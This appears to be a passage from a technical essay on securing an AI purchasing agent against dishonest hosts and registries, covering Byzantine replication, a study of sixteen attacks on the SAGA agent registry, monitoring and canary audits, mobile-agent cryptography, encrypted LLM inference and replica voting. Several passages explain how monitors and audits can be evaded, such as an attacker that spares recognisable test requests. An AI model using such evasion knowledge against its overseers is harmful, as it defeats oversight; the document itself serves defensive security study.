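3. The replicas tell each other which request they received under that number. Each one waits until 2*f* others have sent messages that match the proposal, so a primary that sent conflicting proposals can't get both accepted.
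4. The replicas announce that they are ready to commit. Each waits for 2*f* + 1 such announcements, which may include its own. The decision then survives even if the group has to replace the primary.
5. Each replica carries out the request and replies directly to the client, who accepts a result once *f* + 1 replicas have sent it.

In Viewstamped Replication, only the primary replies to the client, because a primary that answers is assumed to be truthful. A PBFT client can't assume that, so it waits for *f* + 1 matching replies. At most *f* replicas are faulty, so at least one of those replies comes from an honest replica.

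Oglio and Nesterenko (2026), in *QUANTAS 2 An Abstract, Concrete and Byzantine Simulator*, simulated PBFT with 19 replicas, enough to tolerate six faulty ones. The faulty replicas sent one value to half of the group and a conflicting value to the other half. As the number of faulty replicas rose from zero to six, the number of committed values fell from 166 to 134. Beyond six, output rose sharply because the faulty replicas had defeated PBFT. An operator who monitored only the system's speed might mistake the loss of its guarantees for an improvement.

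Checking an answer takes fewer replicas than agreeing on an order. If 2*f* + 1 replicas receive the same input and at most *f* of them lie, at least *f* + 1 will return the same correct answer. A verifier can accept any answer that *f* + 1 replicas return, and the replicas don't need to exchange messages. Tolerating one liar therefore takes three replicas and two matching answers. The replicas must be deterministic and start in the same state, the honest ones must eventually answer, and the verifier must be able to tell who sent each answer so that one replica can't vote twice. Language models make determinism difficult, which affects voting on agents' outputs in practice.

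The spending check is deterministic. If the firm sends the same signed request to three servers that all start from $38, each should find that $42 more is within the cap, and the bookkeeper can accept the answer that two of them give. But honest servers can disagree if they receive requests in a different sequence. If two employees request paper for $42 and toner for $50 at about the same time, either purchase fits within the cap, but together they would bring the total to $130. Each server will therefore approve the request it receives first and refuse the other. To settle the sequence themselves, the servers need an agreement method and a fourth member. The firm could instead number the requests before sending them, but everyone would have to trust whoever does the numbering.

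The minimum of 3*f* + 1 replicas applies under partial synchrony, which allows long, unpredictable delays but assumes that they eventually become bounded. Castro and Liskov need this assumption only for liveness. During a long network failure, their replicas may stop making decisions, but they will not make conflicting ones. They couldn't drop the assumption altogether, because an earlier result shows that no deterministic method can guarantee agreement when delays have no limit.

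Signatures help more when message timing is predictable. Lamport and colleagues showed that if every message arrives within a known time and the generals can sign their messages, the loyal generals can agree on the commander's order however many traitors there are. Without signatures, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal. Under partial synchrony, tolerating *f* faulty replicas takes at least 3*f* + 1 replicas, even with signatures. Signatures prevent a faulty replica from misquoting another, but it can still sign contradictory votes and send them to different replicas. If those replicas can't wait to hear from everyone, they may act before comparing the votes. Some kinds of hardware can prevent this double voting and reduce the number of replicas needed.

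### Raft and its failure model

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a method for keeping identical logs on several machines that is meant to be easier to understand than Paxos, its best-known predecessor. One machine acts as leader, sends each new entry to the others, and commits the entry once a majority has stored it. If the leader stops responding, the others elect a new one. Raft keeps working as long as a majority of the machines is up, so 2*f* + 1 machines can tolerate *f* crashes.

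Several production databases use Raft, which protects only against crashes. The slides *The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (2016) give its failure model as "fail-stop (not Byzantine)". Followers take entries from the leader without checking them against what other followers received, so a dishonest leader could report that it had stored the paper order when it had stored nothing, or send different orders to different followers. If a firm keeps its agent's spending record in a Raft database, the record is protected from a power cut, but an intruder who controls the leader can still falsify it.

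### Sixteen attacks on a registry for agents

In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested what a lying machine could do in SAGA, an architecture in which a service called the Provider keeps a registry of users and their agents and decides which agents may contact each other. The Provider doesn't run the agents, so the study is about the host of a registry, which has different powers from the host of an agent.

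Suppose the office supplier has a sales agent that accepts contact only from customers. The firm's purchasing agent asks the Provider how to reach it. The Provider checks the sales agent's contact policy and quota, then sends the contact details and a one-time key. The two agents use this key to derive a token valid for a limited time and number of requests. When the token expires, the purchasing agent has to ask the Provider again.

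SAGA's designers suggested replicating the Provider with Raft but didn't implement this, so Laws and colleagues built it. Their version has one group of machines for the controller, which handles requests and checks policies, and another for the database. The attacker in their model controls at most *f* of the 2*f* + 1 machines in each group, possibly including the leader. Raft would survive if that many machines crashed.

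The team carried out 16 attacks in six classes:

| Class of attack | Example | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a user out | The controller changes a new user's password before storing it, so the user can't log in | 2 |
| Remove accountability | The controller skips the identity check and admits a user whom nobody can trace | 1 |
| Steal private data | The controller copies a user's e-mail address and password for the attacker | 2 |
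| Block the management of agents | The controller confirms that it has revoked an agent but leaves the agent active | 2 |
| Allow forbidden contact | The controller hands over all of an agent's one-time keys instead of one | 4 |
| Block permitted contact | The database deletes an agent's one-time keys, so no other agent can reach it | 5 |

Eight of the attacks mainly violated integrity, six availability and two confidentiality. A false confirmation is especially dangerous when something has already gone wrong. If someone stole the purchasing agent's credentials and the firm tried to revoke the agent, the Provider could confirm the revocation while suppliers kept dealing with the thief.

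Reinstalling the faulty component from a clean copy would stop most of these attacks, but it wouldn't recover a stolen password or undo a forbidden exchange. It also may not let a locked-out user back in, because SAGA allows one account per person and the corrupted registration may still count as that person's account.

### Four remedies and their costs

Laws and colleagues compared four ways to protect the Provider, all against the version with Raft:

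| Design | Effect on lies | What the design relies on | Throughput | Delay in contacting another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raft only | None | Every machine being truthful | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Byzantine replication | Prevents them | More than two-thirds of each group being honest | About 1% | 2.45 s |
| Monitoring | Detects them after a short delay | The cloud operator and its logs | About 95% | 0.33–0.34 s |
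| Auditing | Detects some of them | Auditors looking like ordinary users | About 85% | 0.33–0.34 s |
| Hybrid | Prevents them for selected agents and detects them for others | Depends on the agent's group | Varies with the mix | 0.63 s on average |

The throughput figures are for the most common class of requests. The delays are for agents in Europe and Asia that use a Provider in the United States.

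Byzantine replication raises each group from 2*f* + 1 to 3*f* + 1 machines. If at most *f* machines in a group are faulty, it prevents every attack on integrity or availability. It doesn't prevent data theft, because every replica holds the data and could leak it. Castro and Liskov acknowledge the same weakness in PBFT.

The 1% figure probably overstates how much Byzantine agreement slows a system in general. The team used RethinkDB for the Raft version and a different database, BigchainDB, for the Byzantine version, so the comparison reflects differences between the products as well as the methods. The replicas also ran as containers on one 16-core computer. In 1999, Castro and Liskov used PBFT to build a replicated file system that was only 3% slower than an ordinary unreplicated one. A file system and a registry do different work, so neither figure can be used to predict the other, but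 the 3% result shows that a hundredfold loss is not inevitable. However, these benchmarks replicated only the database. A Byzantine controller would add some overhead, and someone would have to write it because no ready-made product exists.

The added delay may be acceptable for an individual agent, because the language models spent between 8 and 34 seconds thinking in the team's three test tasks, and an agent needs the Provider only when it has no valid token. The loss of throughput would be a much bigger problem for a Provider with thousands of agents.

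The monitor compares two records to find contradictions. One contains the requests and replies that pass between users and the Provider, captured before they reach the Provider's code. The other contains the changes to the database, which the monitor can read directly from disk. Each request has an identifier, so a checking program can find the matching change and work out what it should have been. A change without a request suggests a forgery, and a request without a change suggests that someone suppressed the request. The program also recalculates each decision to allow or refuse contact. In the tests, it waited 100 milliseconds before treating a change as missing, and it found every attack the team introduced.

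Monitoring works well against an intruder who has taken over the Provider's software. It doesn't help against a dishonest cloud operator, because the operator runs the monitor. It is also unlikely to detect password theft, since copying data leaves both records unchanged.

Users can audit the Provider without the operator's help. An auditor sends canary requests, which are test requests with a known correct answer. In each cycle the auditor tries to register a user with invalid credentials, revokes a test agent and then tries to reach it, and creates one pair of agents that may communicate and one pair that may not. Suppose the attacker interferes with each request with probability α, and a check notices interference with probability *q*. If a cycle has *m* checks and a new cycle starts every δ seconds, the expected time to detection is

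δ / (1 − (1 − α*q*)ᵐ).

With four checks every 15 seconds and *q* = 1, an attacker who interferes with 30% of requests can expect to last about 20 seconds, and one who interferes with 1% a little over six minutes.

The formula makes the strong assumption that the attacker chooses requests at random and can't recognise the auditor. A rival that wanted to cut off the purchasing agent would tamper with that agent's requests and treat everyone else correctly, including the auditor's test agents. The audits could then run for years without finding anything. The team's experiment doesn't address this case, because its attacks affected users indiscriminately. Auditing also takes up capacity, and the 85% figure comes from a test in which audits made up a quarter of all traffic.

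The hybrid design divides users and agents into shards, each with its own Provider. Agents with sensitive duties go to a shard with Byzantine replication, and the others go to cheaper shards with monitoring. With one Byzantine shard and nine monitored ones, the average delay was about twice that of the Raft version. This average understates the delay for agents in the protected shard, which still wait for Byzantine agreement each time they use the Provider. The design saves money by giving most agents weaker protection, so someone has to decide in advance which agents an attacker would target.

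### Applying the remedies to an agent's host

The performance figures are specific to a registry, but the ideas behind monitoring and auditing could also help the firm check its rented server. For monitoring, the firm needs a second record that the server can't alter, such as the supplier's list of orders. The bookkeeper can request that list and match it with the agent's log by order number, which would reveal invented confirmations and unrecorded purchases. This check covers only actions recorded by an honest outsider, and the supplier has no record of the prompt or of the model that answered it.

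Canary requests are harder to adapt because they need a correct answer that the auditor knows in advance, as with a registry request. The bookkeeper could still test the spending cap by entering a false stock count that should lead to an order above the cap, then checking that the server refuses it. But she can't test the agent's choice of one shop over another this way, because an honest model might have chosen either.

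A canary is also easier to recognise on an agent's host. An auditor of SAGA can hide among many users, but the rented server is used by a single firm and has access to everything the agent reads. If most stock counts arrive from the storeroom at nine in the morning, one that arrives from the bookkeeper's computer at noon will stand out. A failed canary can also do more harm on a host. If the purchasing agent's host fails one, the supplier may deliver sixty reams of paper, whereas a failure at a registry may only result in two test agents exchanging a message.

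## Whether an agent can protect itself by software alone

The bookkeeper's tests examine the rented server from outside, but the firm could also build checks into the purchasing agent itself. Before each order, the agent might hash its own code, compare the result with a stored value, and stop if they differ. This would catch a damaged file, but an administrator of the server could change the stored value along with the code.

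### The simulation argument

More elaborate checks fail for a general reason:

1. The host supplies every input that the agent receives and executes every instruction in its code.
2. Any check that the agent makes of its host is part of that code, so the host runs the check too.
3. A dishonest host can therefore supply exactly what an honest one would, and nothing inside the agent will differ.

Let *s*ₜ be the agent's complete state after *t* steps and *x*ₜ its next input. The agent's code, *A*, determines what follows:

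*s*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ).

If two hosts start the agent in the same state and give it the same inputs, it passes through the same states on both. Any check the agent runs depends only on its state, so it returns the same answer on each host. A check that passes every honest host must therefore also pass a dishonest host that imitates one. Random numbers don't help, because they are inputs too.

Imitation can do harm even though the host then runs the agent correctly, because the host also decides what happens to the outputs. It could connect the agent to a fake supplier that confirms every order, while an administrator places different orders with the real one. Often the host doesn't need imitation at all, because it can edit the check to always succeed.

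Researchers who studied mobile agents in the 1990s called this the malicious host problem. In *Security for Mobile Agents*, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup found no reliable way for an agent's owner to authenticate an interpreter, the program on a host that executes the agent's instructions. A competitor who owns the host is unlikely to let anyone inspect its memory. A checking program on the same host might itself have been altered, and any program used to check it would need checking too. Test runs are also unlikely to reveal tampering, because a careful attacker makes it matter only in rare but important cases.

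In an example from Farmer and colleagues, an agent visits the servers of two competing airlines, compares fares and books a flight. The second server can raise the first airline's fare in the agent's memory, or jump straight to the instruction that books with the second airline. If the second airline is cheaper, the first server can change the number of seats from two to 100, so that the agent fills the competitor's flight with false reservations and later customers have to book with the first airline. Farmer and colleagues recommend making critical decisions on a neutral host and sealing the unchanging parts of an agent cryptographically. If the customer had signed the number of seats, the second airline could have detected the change, because its own server would check the signature.

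They also argue that an owner normally can't check whether a host ran an agent faithfully, because an owner who knew the right result wouldn't have needed the agent. This is too strong, since an answer can be much easier to check than to find. If an agent searches a hundred shops for paper under $40, the bookkeeper can confirm an offer it finds with one phone call, though that wouldn't show whether another shop was cheaper.

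### Secrets, signatures and remote models

Part of the purchasing agent runs outside its host, because the model provider runs the language model and perhaps a web search tool. The model could search for the date and notice that the prompt says it is Wednesday when it is Tuesday. However, the host can leave the search tool out of its request. It also receives the model's reply, so it can discard any warning and send a new prompt. Detecting a lie is of little use unless the warning can reach someone without passing through the host.

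A signed message from outside is another input that the host can't invent. Suppose the supplier signs its order confirmations. The agent can check them with the supplier's public key, but the host can replace the key or skip the check. The signature is more useful to the bookkeeper, who checks it on her own computer. The server can't show her a confirmation for an order that the supplier never received, but it can show her last week's confirmation again. She can prevent this by sending a fresh random number that the supplier must include in its signed reply. The server can still withhold the reply, and she can't tell whether it has done so or the supplier is slow.

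An agent with a secret key that its host couldn't read or use would be much better protected, because it could sign its own orders and the host couldn't alter them unnoticed. But ordinary software can't keep such a key. Yee's *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* (1997) warns that a malicious server can read an agent's entire internal state, so agents have "no hopes of keeping cryptographic keys secret". Encrypting the key doesn't solve the problem, as Farmer and colleagues point out, because the host then needs a master key to let the agent use it.

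A key can still protect results the agent has already collected if the agent erases it in time. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes Yee's method for agents that collect results from several hosts. The agent uses a different secret key on each host to compute a checksum of the result, then erases that key before moving on, so a later host can't alter the result without the owner noticing. The protection fails if a malicious host keeps a copy of its key and either the agent returns or the host conspires with a later one. The method also doesn't stop a host from giving a false result.

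Jansen and Karygiannis conclude that an agent is "completely susceptible" to the platform that runs it. The agent may be able to detect bad behaviour by the platform, but it can't prevent it. Yee's project proposed putting trusted hardware inside the server, according to a grant summary on Grantome. Other researchers tried to protect the agent with software alone by hiding its workings from the host.

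### Obfuscation and hidden triggers

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is very hard to understand. Fritz Hohl proposed turning a whole agent into a black box that a host could run but not read or alter undetected. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, nobody knew a general way to do this, so Hohl suggested a weaker version in which the agent and its data expire before an attacker is likely to have unscrambled them. For example, if the purchasing agent's password for the supplier changed every ten minutes, a host that took an hour to find it would have a password that no longer worked.

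It is hard to choose a protection period, such as ten minutes. Jansen and Karygiannis object that nobody could measure how long a given amount of scrambling would protect the agent, and that no known technique could establish the minimum effort an attacker would need. If the owner overestimated the period, the agent would be unprotected for part of it, and the owner would have no sign that the protection had ended.

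In 2001, cryptographers proved that no method can turn every program into a perfect black box. By a perfect black box they meant that anything a person can learn from the obfuscated program could also be learned by giving it inputs and observing the outputs. Two contrived programs show why this is impossible in general:

- Program C contains two long random numbers, *a* and *b*. It returns *b* when its input is *a*, and 0 for every other input.
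- Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b*. Otherwise it returns 0.

Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can give C to D as an input and get 1. Someone who can only query them has no realistic chance of guessing *a*, so they can't tell C from a program that always returns 0. Having the code therefore lets someone learn something they couldn't learn from queries. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but it leaves open whether people can hide particular kinds of program, which may include useful parts of an agent.

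Even if the agent's code were a perfect black box, the host could still feed the agent false inputs, restore an old record or discard its orders, because none of this requires understanding the code.

Environmental key generation hides only what an agent will do under a certain condition. Suppose the firm wants its agent to place a large order if a catalogue lists a particular brand of paper, but doesn't want to reveal this interest to the host. The firm encrypts the instruction with a key derived from the brand name and gives the agent only a hash of the name. The agent hashes each name in the catalogue, and when one matches, it derives the key from that name and decrypts the instruction.

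The host can't read the name or the instruction from the agent's code until the brand appears, but it can guess the name, and trying every paper brand on the market would not take long. Jansen and Karygiannis identify a more basic weakness. A host with complete control of the agent can change it to print the unlocked instruction, instead of carrying it out, when the condition is met.

### Computing with encrypted functions

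Sander and Tschudin wrote in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (1998) that people generally believed mobile code couldn't keep its computation private without tamper-resistant hardware. They proposed letting the host compute with a function it couldn't read.

A simple formula shows how this can work. Suppose the firm ranks shops by a score of 3 × price + 2 × delivery days, where a lower score is better, and wants to keep the weights 3 and 2 secret. It sends each shop an agent that carries the encrypted weights E(3) and E(2). The encryption is homomorphic, which means that people can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In this case, they need to be able to add two encrypted numbers and multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one. A shop that charges $42 and delivers in four days calculates

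42 · E(3) + 4 · E(2) = E(126 + 8) = E(134).

The firm decrypts the result and gets a score of 134. The shop has done the calculation without learning the weights. But it could instead ignore the formula and send back E(3), which the agent already contains. The firm would decrypt this to a score of 3, better than any honest shop could achieve. The encryption keeps the weights secret, but it doesn't show that the shop used them as instructed.

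Sander and Tschudin's method worked only for a limited class of formulas. According to Tate and Xu's *Mobile Agent Security Through Multi-Agent Cryptographic Protocols*, later researchers extended the approach to any function that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time.

An agent could sign orders without revealing its signing key if the key were hidden inside an encrypted function. Jansen and Karygiannis describe this possibility, but warn that encrypted functions don't prevent replay or stop the host from trying many inputs. A host that can choose the message to sign has little need of the key. Even if the firm wrote the function so that it never signed an order above $100, the host could run it repeatedly and collect as many signed $100 orders as it liked, because it can reset any running total that the function keeps.

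*Cryptographic security for mobile code* identifies another limit, which is that computing with encrypted functions works only if the agent's owner alone learns the result. If the host needs some of the output, the scheme requires at least a minimally trusted third party. An agent usually has to give its host something readable, such as an order to send.

Tate and Xu use outside help to obtain integrity as well as privacy. Their agent carries an encrypted circuit, a calculation broken into simple logical steps in which random strings stand for 0 and 1. The host doesn't know which string means which. It needs help to obtain the strings for its own input, and the helpers release only one string for each bit. The host can therefore run the circuit on one input, but can't keep trying others until it likes the outcome. An earlier protocol relied on a single trusted third party for this step. Tate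 and Xu divide the job among *n* agents on different hosts, and choose a safety level *s* so that fewer than *s* colluding hosts learn nothing they shouldn't. The number of agents needed to complete the work is

*t* = ⌈(*n* + *s*) / 2⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With five agents and *s* = 3, two colluding hosts learn nothing extra, and any four agents can finish the job.

Tate and Xu accept that software may be literally unable to prevent tampering, but argue that cryptography can make meaningful tampering impossible. Their protocol supports this argument for small calculations, provided that not too many hosts collude. A circuit that keeps the lower of two 32-bit bids takes up less than nine kilobytes. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each piece of text it produces, so the same approach would need far more computing resources there. In 2004, Pleisch and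 Schiper's *Approaches to Fault-Tolerant and Transactional Mobile Agent Execution* still described the problem of malicious hosts as "not adequately resolved".

### Language models on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server run long calculations on encrypted data. Current work on language models usually hides the input but not the model. The client encrypts the prompt and keeps the secret key. The server has a readable copy of the model, computes on the encrypted prompt, and returns an encrypted result.

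Most of the overhead comes from adapting the model to the operations the encryption supports. CKKS, a common scheme, supports approximate addition and multiplication, so programmers must replace functions such as square roots and exponentials with polynomials. Each multiplication also reduces how many more can be done on an encrypted number, and restoring that capacity requires a slow operation called bootstrapping.

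In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B, a small open model, took 366.4 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens (short pieces of text, about 100 words in all) on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time for a prompt of this size to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times don't include generating the reply, which takes just under 100 seconds per token according to *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the purchasing agent would take up to 83 minutes to write a 50-token order. Its prompt would also be much longer than 128 tokens.

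Computing times are falling quickly. With BERT-Base, an older and much smaller model, a system by You and colleagues took 24.6 seconds on one A100 processor, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. The loss of quality also seems small. When Fan and colleagues replaced Llama's functions with polynomials, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 12.67 to 12.79. That test ran without encryption. The encrypted version was tested on only one prompt, run three times, and produced the expected next token each time.

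Faster encryption wouldn't make these systems safe against a Byzantine host. Fan and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server and explicitly exclude one that deviates from the protocol. Yu and colleagues also assume that both sides follow the protocol. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) calls this the standard threat model for private inference.

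Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, which also makes tampering easy. If an encrypted result is 6, the server can multiply it by 10 without learning its value, and the client will decrypt 60. The server could also run a smaller model on the encrypted prompt, and the client would still decrypt a fluent answer. To rule out such tampering, the client would need a separate proof from the server that it had done the right calculation.

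Hiding the prompts from the server makes some lies harder to target. The server then can't cheat only on large orders, or run the model 20 times and pick the answer that favours a certain shop. It may still learn something from what the client does next.

Agents have a further difficulty because the orchestration code has to read the model's output at every turn. The purchasing agent's code can't easily check a $42 order against the cap and send it to the supplier while the order is encrypted. If the rented server has the decryption key, it can read everything. If the firm keeps the key and decrypts each reply on its own computer, it can also check the spending and place the order there, but then that computer is hosting the orchestration code.

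## Running the agent on several hosts and voting

If the firm doesn't trust any one server, it can run the purchasing agent on several and act only on an answer that most of them give. In *Cryptographic Support for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing* (1996), Minsky, van Renesse and colleagues worked out how to do this for mobile agents without special hardware. They found that copying the agent and counting votes was not enough, because hosts that had never run the agent could vote too.

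### A pipeline of replicated stages

The agent starts at a source, visits a series of hosts, and delivers its result to an actuator, the machine that acts on it. Each stop is one stage of a pipeline. For example, a shopping agent might collect offers to sell paper at the first stage, discard those with late delivery at the second, and pick the cheapest at the third. With one host per stage, a single lying host can ruin the order, because every later host works from what it receives.

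Minsky and colleagues therefore run each stage on several hosts. With three hosts per stage, the procedure is as follows:

1. The source sends a copy of the agent to each host of the first stage.
2. Each host runs its copy and sends the result to all three hosts of the next stage.
3. Each of those hosts waits for two matching results and continues from them.
4. The actuator also waits for two matching results, then acts.

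One host at each stage can now lie without changing the order. But if the hosts voted only at the end, the three copies would travel separately, and one liar on each of two routes would spoil two of the three results.

Two copies of an agent can be enough for a simple task if only one host is malicious. Pleisch and Schiper describe a method by Yee in which one copy visits a list of airlines in order and the other visits them in reverse. A malicious airline can erase the fares a copy has already collected, but not those the copy collects afterwards. Every honest airline's fare therefore survives in at least one copy. The owner can still miss the best price if the malicious airline offers it.

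### Impostors at the last stage

An agent may choose its next hosts based on what it has found so far, so the actuator may not know in advance which hosts' results to expect. Two malicious hosts that the agent never visited could then claim to belong to the last stage and send the same false order, and the actuator would count two matching votes out of three.

To exclude impostors, the agent can carry a secret that only the source and the actuator know at the start. A lying host could read the secret if its copy carried all of it, so the source splits it into 2*k* − 1 fragments, one for each replica. Any *k* fragments recover the secret, while fewer reveal nothing. With three replicas, *k* is 2, and the source can draw a random line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the secret number, then give each copy one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret,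 but one point is not enough because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere.

In the simplest scheme, each host forwards its fragment to a different host at the next stage. This fails even with one liar per stage. A liar at the first stage keeps fragment 1. The honest hosts outvote its false result, but a liar at the second stage then receives fragment 2. Together the two liars can recover the secret and send the actuator any order.

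The fix is to split the fragments again at every stage. Each host divides what it holds into three new pieces and sends one to each host of the next stage. The first lying host still knows fragment 1. The second has only one piece of each fragment and needs two to recover any of them, so together the two hosts have only one complete fragment.

However, each piece is as long as the data it came from, so messages grow by a factor of 2*k* − 1 at every stage. Over five stages, a 32-byte secret would grow to 32 × 3⁵ = 7,776 bytes with three replicas, and to more than half a megabyte with seven.

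Minsky and colleagues developed two protocols that avoid this growth. One renews the secret after each vote, so fragments from before and after the vote can't be combined. Its messages stay the same size, but it needs a setup phase. The other replaces the secret with chains of authentication, and its messages grow only in proportion to the number of stages and replicas.

In 1997, Fred Schneider, a member of the team, returned to the problem of authenticating voters. In his version of the chains, as Pleisch and Schiper explain it, every copy of the agent carries certificates that describe its route. Nobody can forge an honest host's certificate, but any host can check it. A host first rejects copies that don't come from the right senders, then looks for matching copies from a majority of the previous stage. These checks exclude impostors, but the scheme still requires a majority of honest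 hosts at every stage.

A malicious host could also destroy its fragment of the secret, so that the honest copies can't prove where they came from. Minsky and colleagues propose verifiable secret sharing, which lets participants recover the secret correctly even if some hosts misbehave, or discover together that the source never distributed one.

### Voting and slow hosts

The team measured how long voting takes, using 14 Sun workstations and one, three, five or seven replicas. They simulated an agent's move by sending a message between workstations. Increasing the number of hosts visited between votes from one to ten markedly reduced the average time per host, but increasing it further hardly reduced it.

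Voting sometimes saved time, because a voter needs only a majority and can ignore the slowest copies. In one test, the copies voted after every five moves, and each host had a 2% chance of being 350 times slower than normal. A single agent took about six times as long as without slow hosts. The slowdown was 20% with three copies and negligible with seven. Over five moves, a copy has a 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% chance of meeting a slow host, but the chance that at least two of three copies do so is 2.6%.

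These tests measured delay, not how well voting withstands lying hosts. They also left out the cost of the work itself, which matters more for an agent that calls a language model. Three replicas that each call the model cost about three times as much in model fees as one.

### Getting the same answer from honest hosts

The purchasing agent doesn't travel, so the firm can use a single stage of three servers from three companies, with the supplier as the actuator. Voting protects the orders if honest servers give the same answer to the same input, the servers fail independently, the supplier can identify the voters, and each order takes effect only once.

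Problems start with the inputs. If each server looks up the price of paper itself, one might see $42 and another, a minute later, $44. If one server looks it up for all three, it could lie about the price. The supplier could solve this by signing a price quote that the firm sends to every server.

Servers given identical inputs can still produce different orders, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The firm can start the random-number generator on every server from the same number, called a seed, or set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it always choose the most likely token. Neither setting guarantees identical orders, because the scores the model assigns to tokens can also vary.

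The variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which its processor adds numbers, so one user's answer can depend on how many others are using the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the variation.

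The lab asked one large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each. The most common one appeared 78 times. If those frequencies are typical, two honest runs match at most 7.8% of the time, and at least two of three honest servers match at most 23.4% of the time. A vote on the full text would therefore usually fail even if every server were honest.

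Shorter outputs are easier to match. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". An order for paper might take 50 tokens, so the supplier should compare only the item, quantity and price and ignore any explanation. This helps less if the model reasons at length before it orders. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 350 requests run alone and then again in changing batches. Many pairs of answers agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched again for more than a few. In an agent, the altered text also becomes part of the next prompt.

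One remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and a batch-invariant one adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, they increased the time for 1,000 shorter answers from 26 to 42 seconds.

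The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, the batch-invariant mode slowed all of them, though only one needed a repeatable answer, and total output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens a second. Their own system generates text at full speed, recalculates it in fixed-size windows, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back, and it skips the check for requests that don't need repeatable answers.

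Besides batch size, a server may vary how it divides a long prompt into chunks and whether it reuses calculations from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. The tests compared the models' raw scores bit by bit, which is stricter than a vote needs, because a tiny change in a score often leaves the chosen token the same.

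Qin and colleagues also built an engine whose scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they supported this with machine-checked proofs. The engine is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. Its guarantee applies to a fixed model and configuration, including the relevant hardware and software. The guarantee covers repeatability but not correctness, so an engine that always made the same mistake would satisfy the definition.

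Exact matching therefore works best if all three servers have the same processors and run the same software, which three independent companies may not offer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that results varied even at temperature 0. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 nearly eliminated the variation in accuracy, but it doubles the memory that the model's parameters occupy. Even when accuracy on a test is stable, individual answers may still differ.

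The firm could instead accept small differences. *DiFR* (2025) notes that exact comparison is simple when the model, software and device are fixed, but that real services often mix them. For a numerical answer, such as a forecast of next month's paper use, the firm can take the median of three replies. If only one server lies, the median can't fall outside the range of the two honest answers. For text, the firm can allow small differences in the model's scores, but this gives a dishonest server some freedom. If two shops are almost tied, the server can choose the one it prefers and blame rounding.

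All this assumes that the servers run the model themselves. In the firm's original setup, they call a model provider instead, and the firm can't choose the provider's kernels, so three calls may return three different orders. If one server makes the call and shares the reply, the other two can't tell whether that server altered it unless the provider signs the reply.

### Hosts that fail together

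Suppose each of three servers lies with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and that liars agree on the same false order. The probability that at least two lie is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

This is about one-seventh of the risk with a single server. Now add a 0.02 chance that a common cause corrupts every server at once, such as a flaw in the agent's software or a stolen password that works on all of them. The probability of a false majority becomes

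0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.027.

Extra servers do little to reduce the risk from a common cause:

| Number of servers | False majority, independent lies only | False majority, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.00725 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.0002 | 0.020 |

Halving the probability of a common cause to 0.01 would lower the risk with three servers to about 0.017, a larger reduction than adding four more servers would give. Pleisch and Schiper consider independent failure a reasonable assumption for crashes but a much stronger one for Byzantine faults, because an attack that succeeds against one server may succeed against its exact copies. Using different processors and software makes a shared flaw less likely, but it also makes model output harder to repeat exactly, so honest servers have more trouble agreeing.

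Even the figures that assume independence understate the risk from a deliberate attack, because an intruder who needs two servers will look for the two weakest and keep trying after the first success. For the supplier, a firm that holds the administrator's password for all three servers is also a common cause of failure, even if it rents them from different companies.

Independent lies are more likely to produce a false majority when hosts vote less often, as in the faster runs that Minsky and colleagues measured. Suppose an agent with three copies passes through ten stages, and each host again lies with probability 0.05. If the hosts vote at every stage, the chance of at least one false majority is about 7%. If they vote only after the tenth stage, each copy has a 40% chance of having met a lying host, and the chance of a false majority is about 35%.

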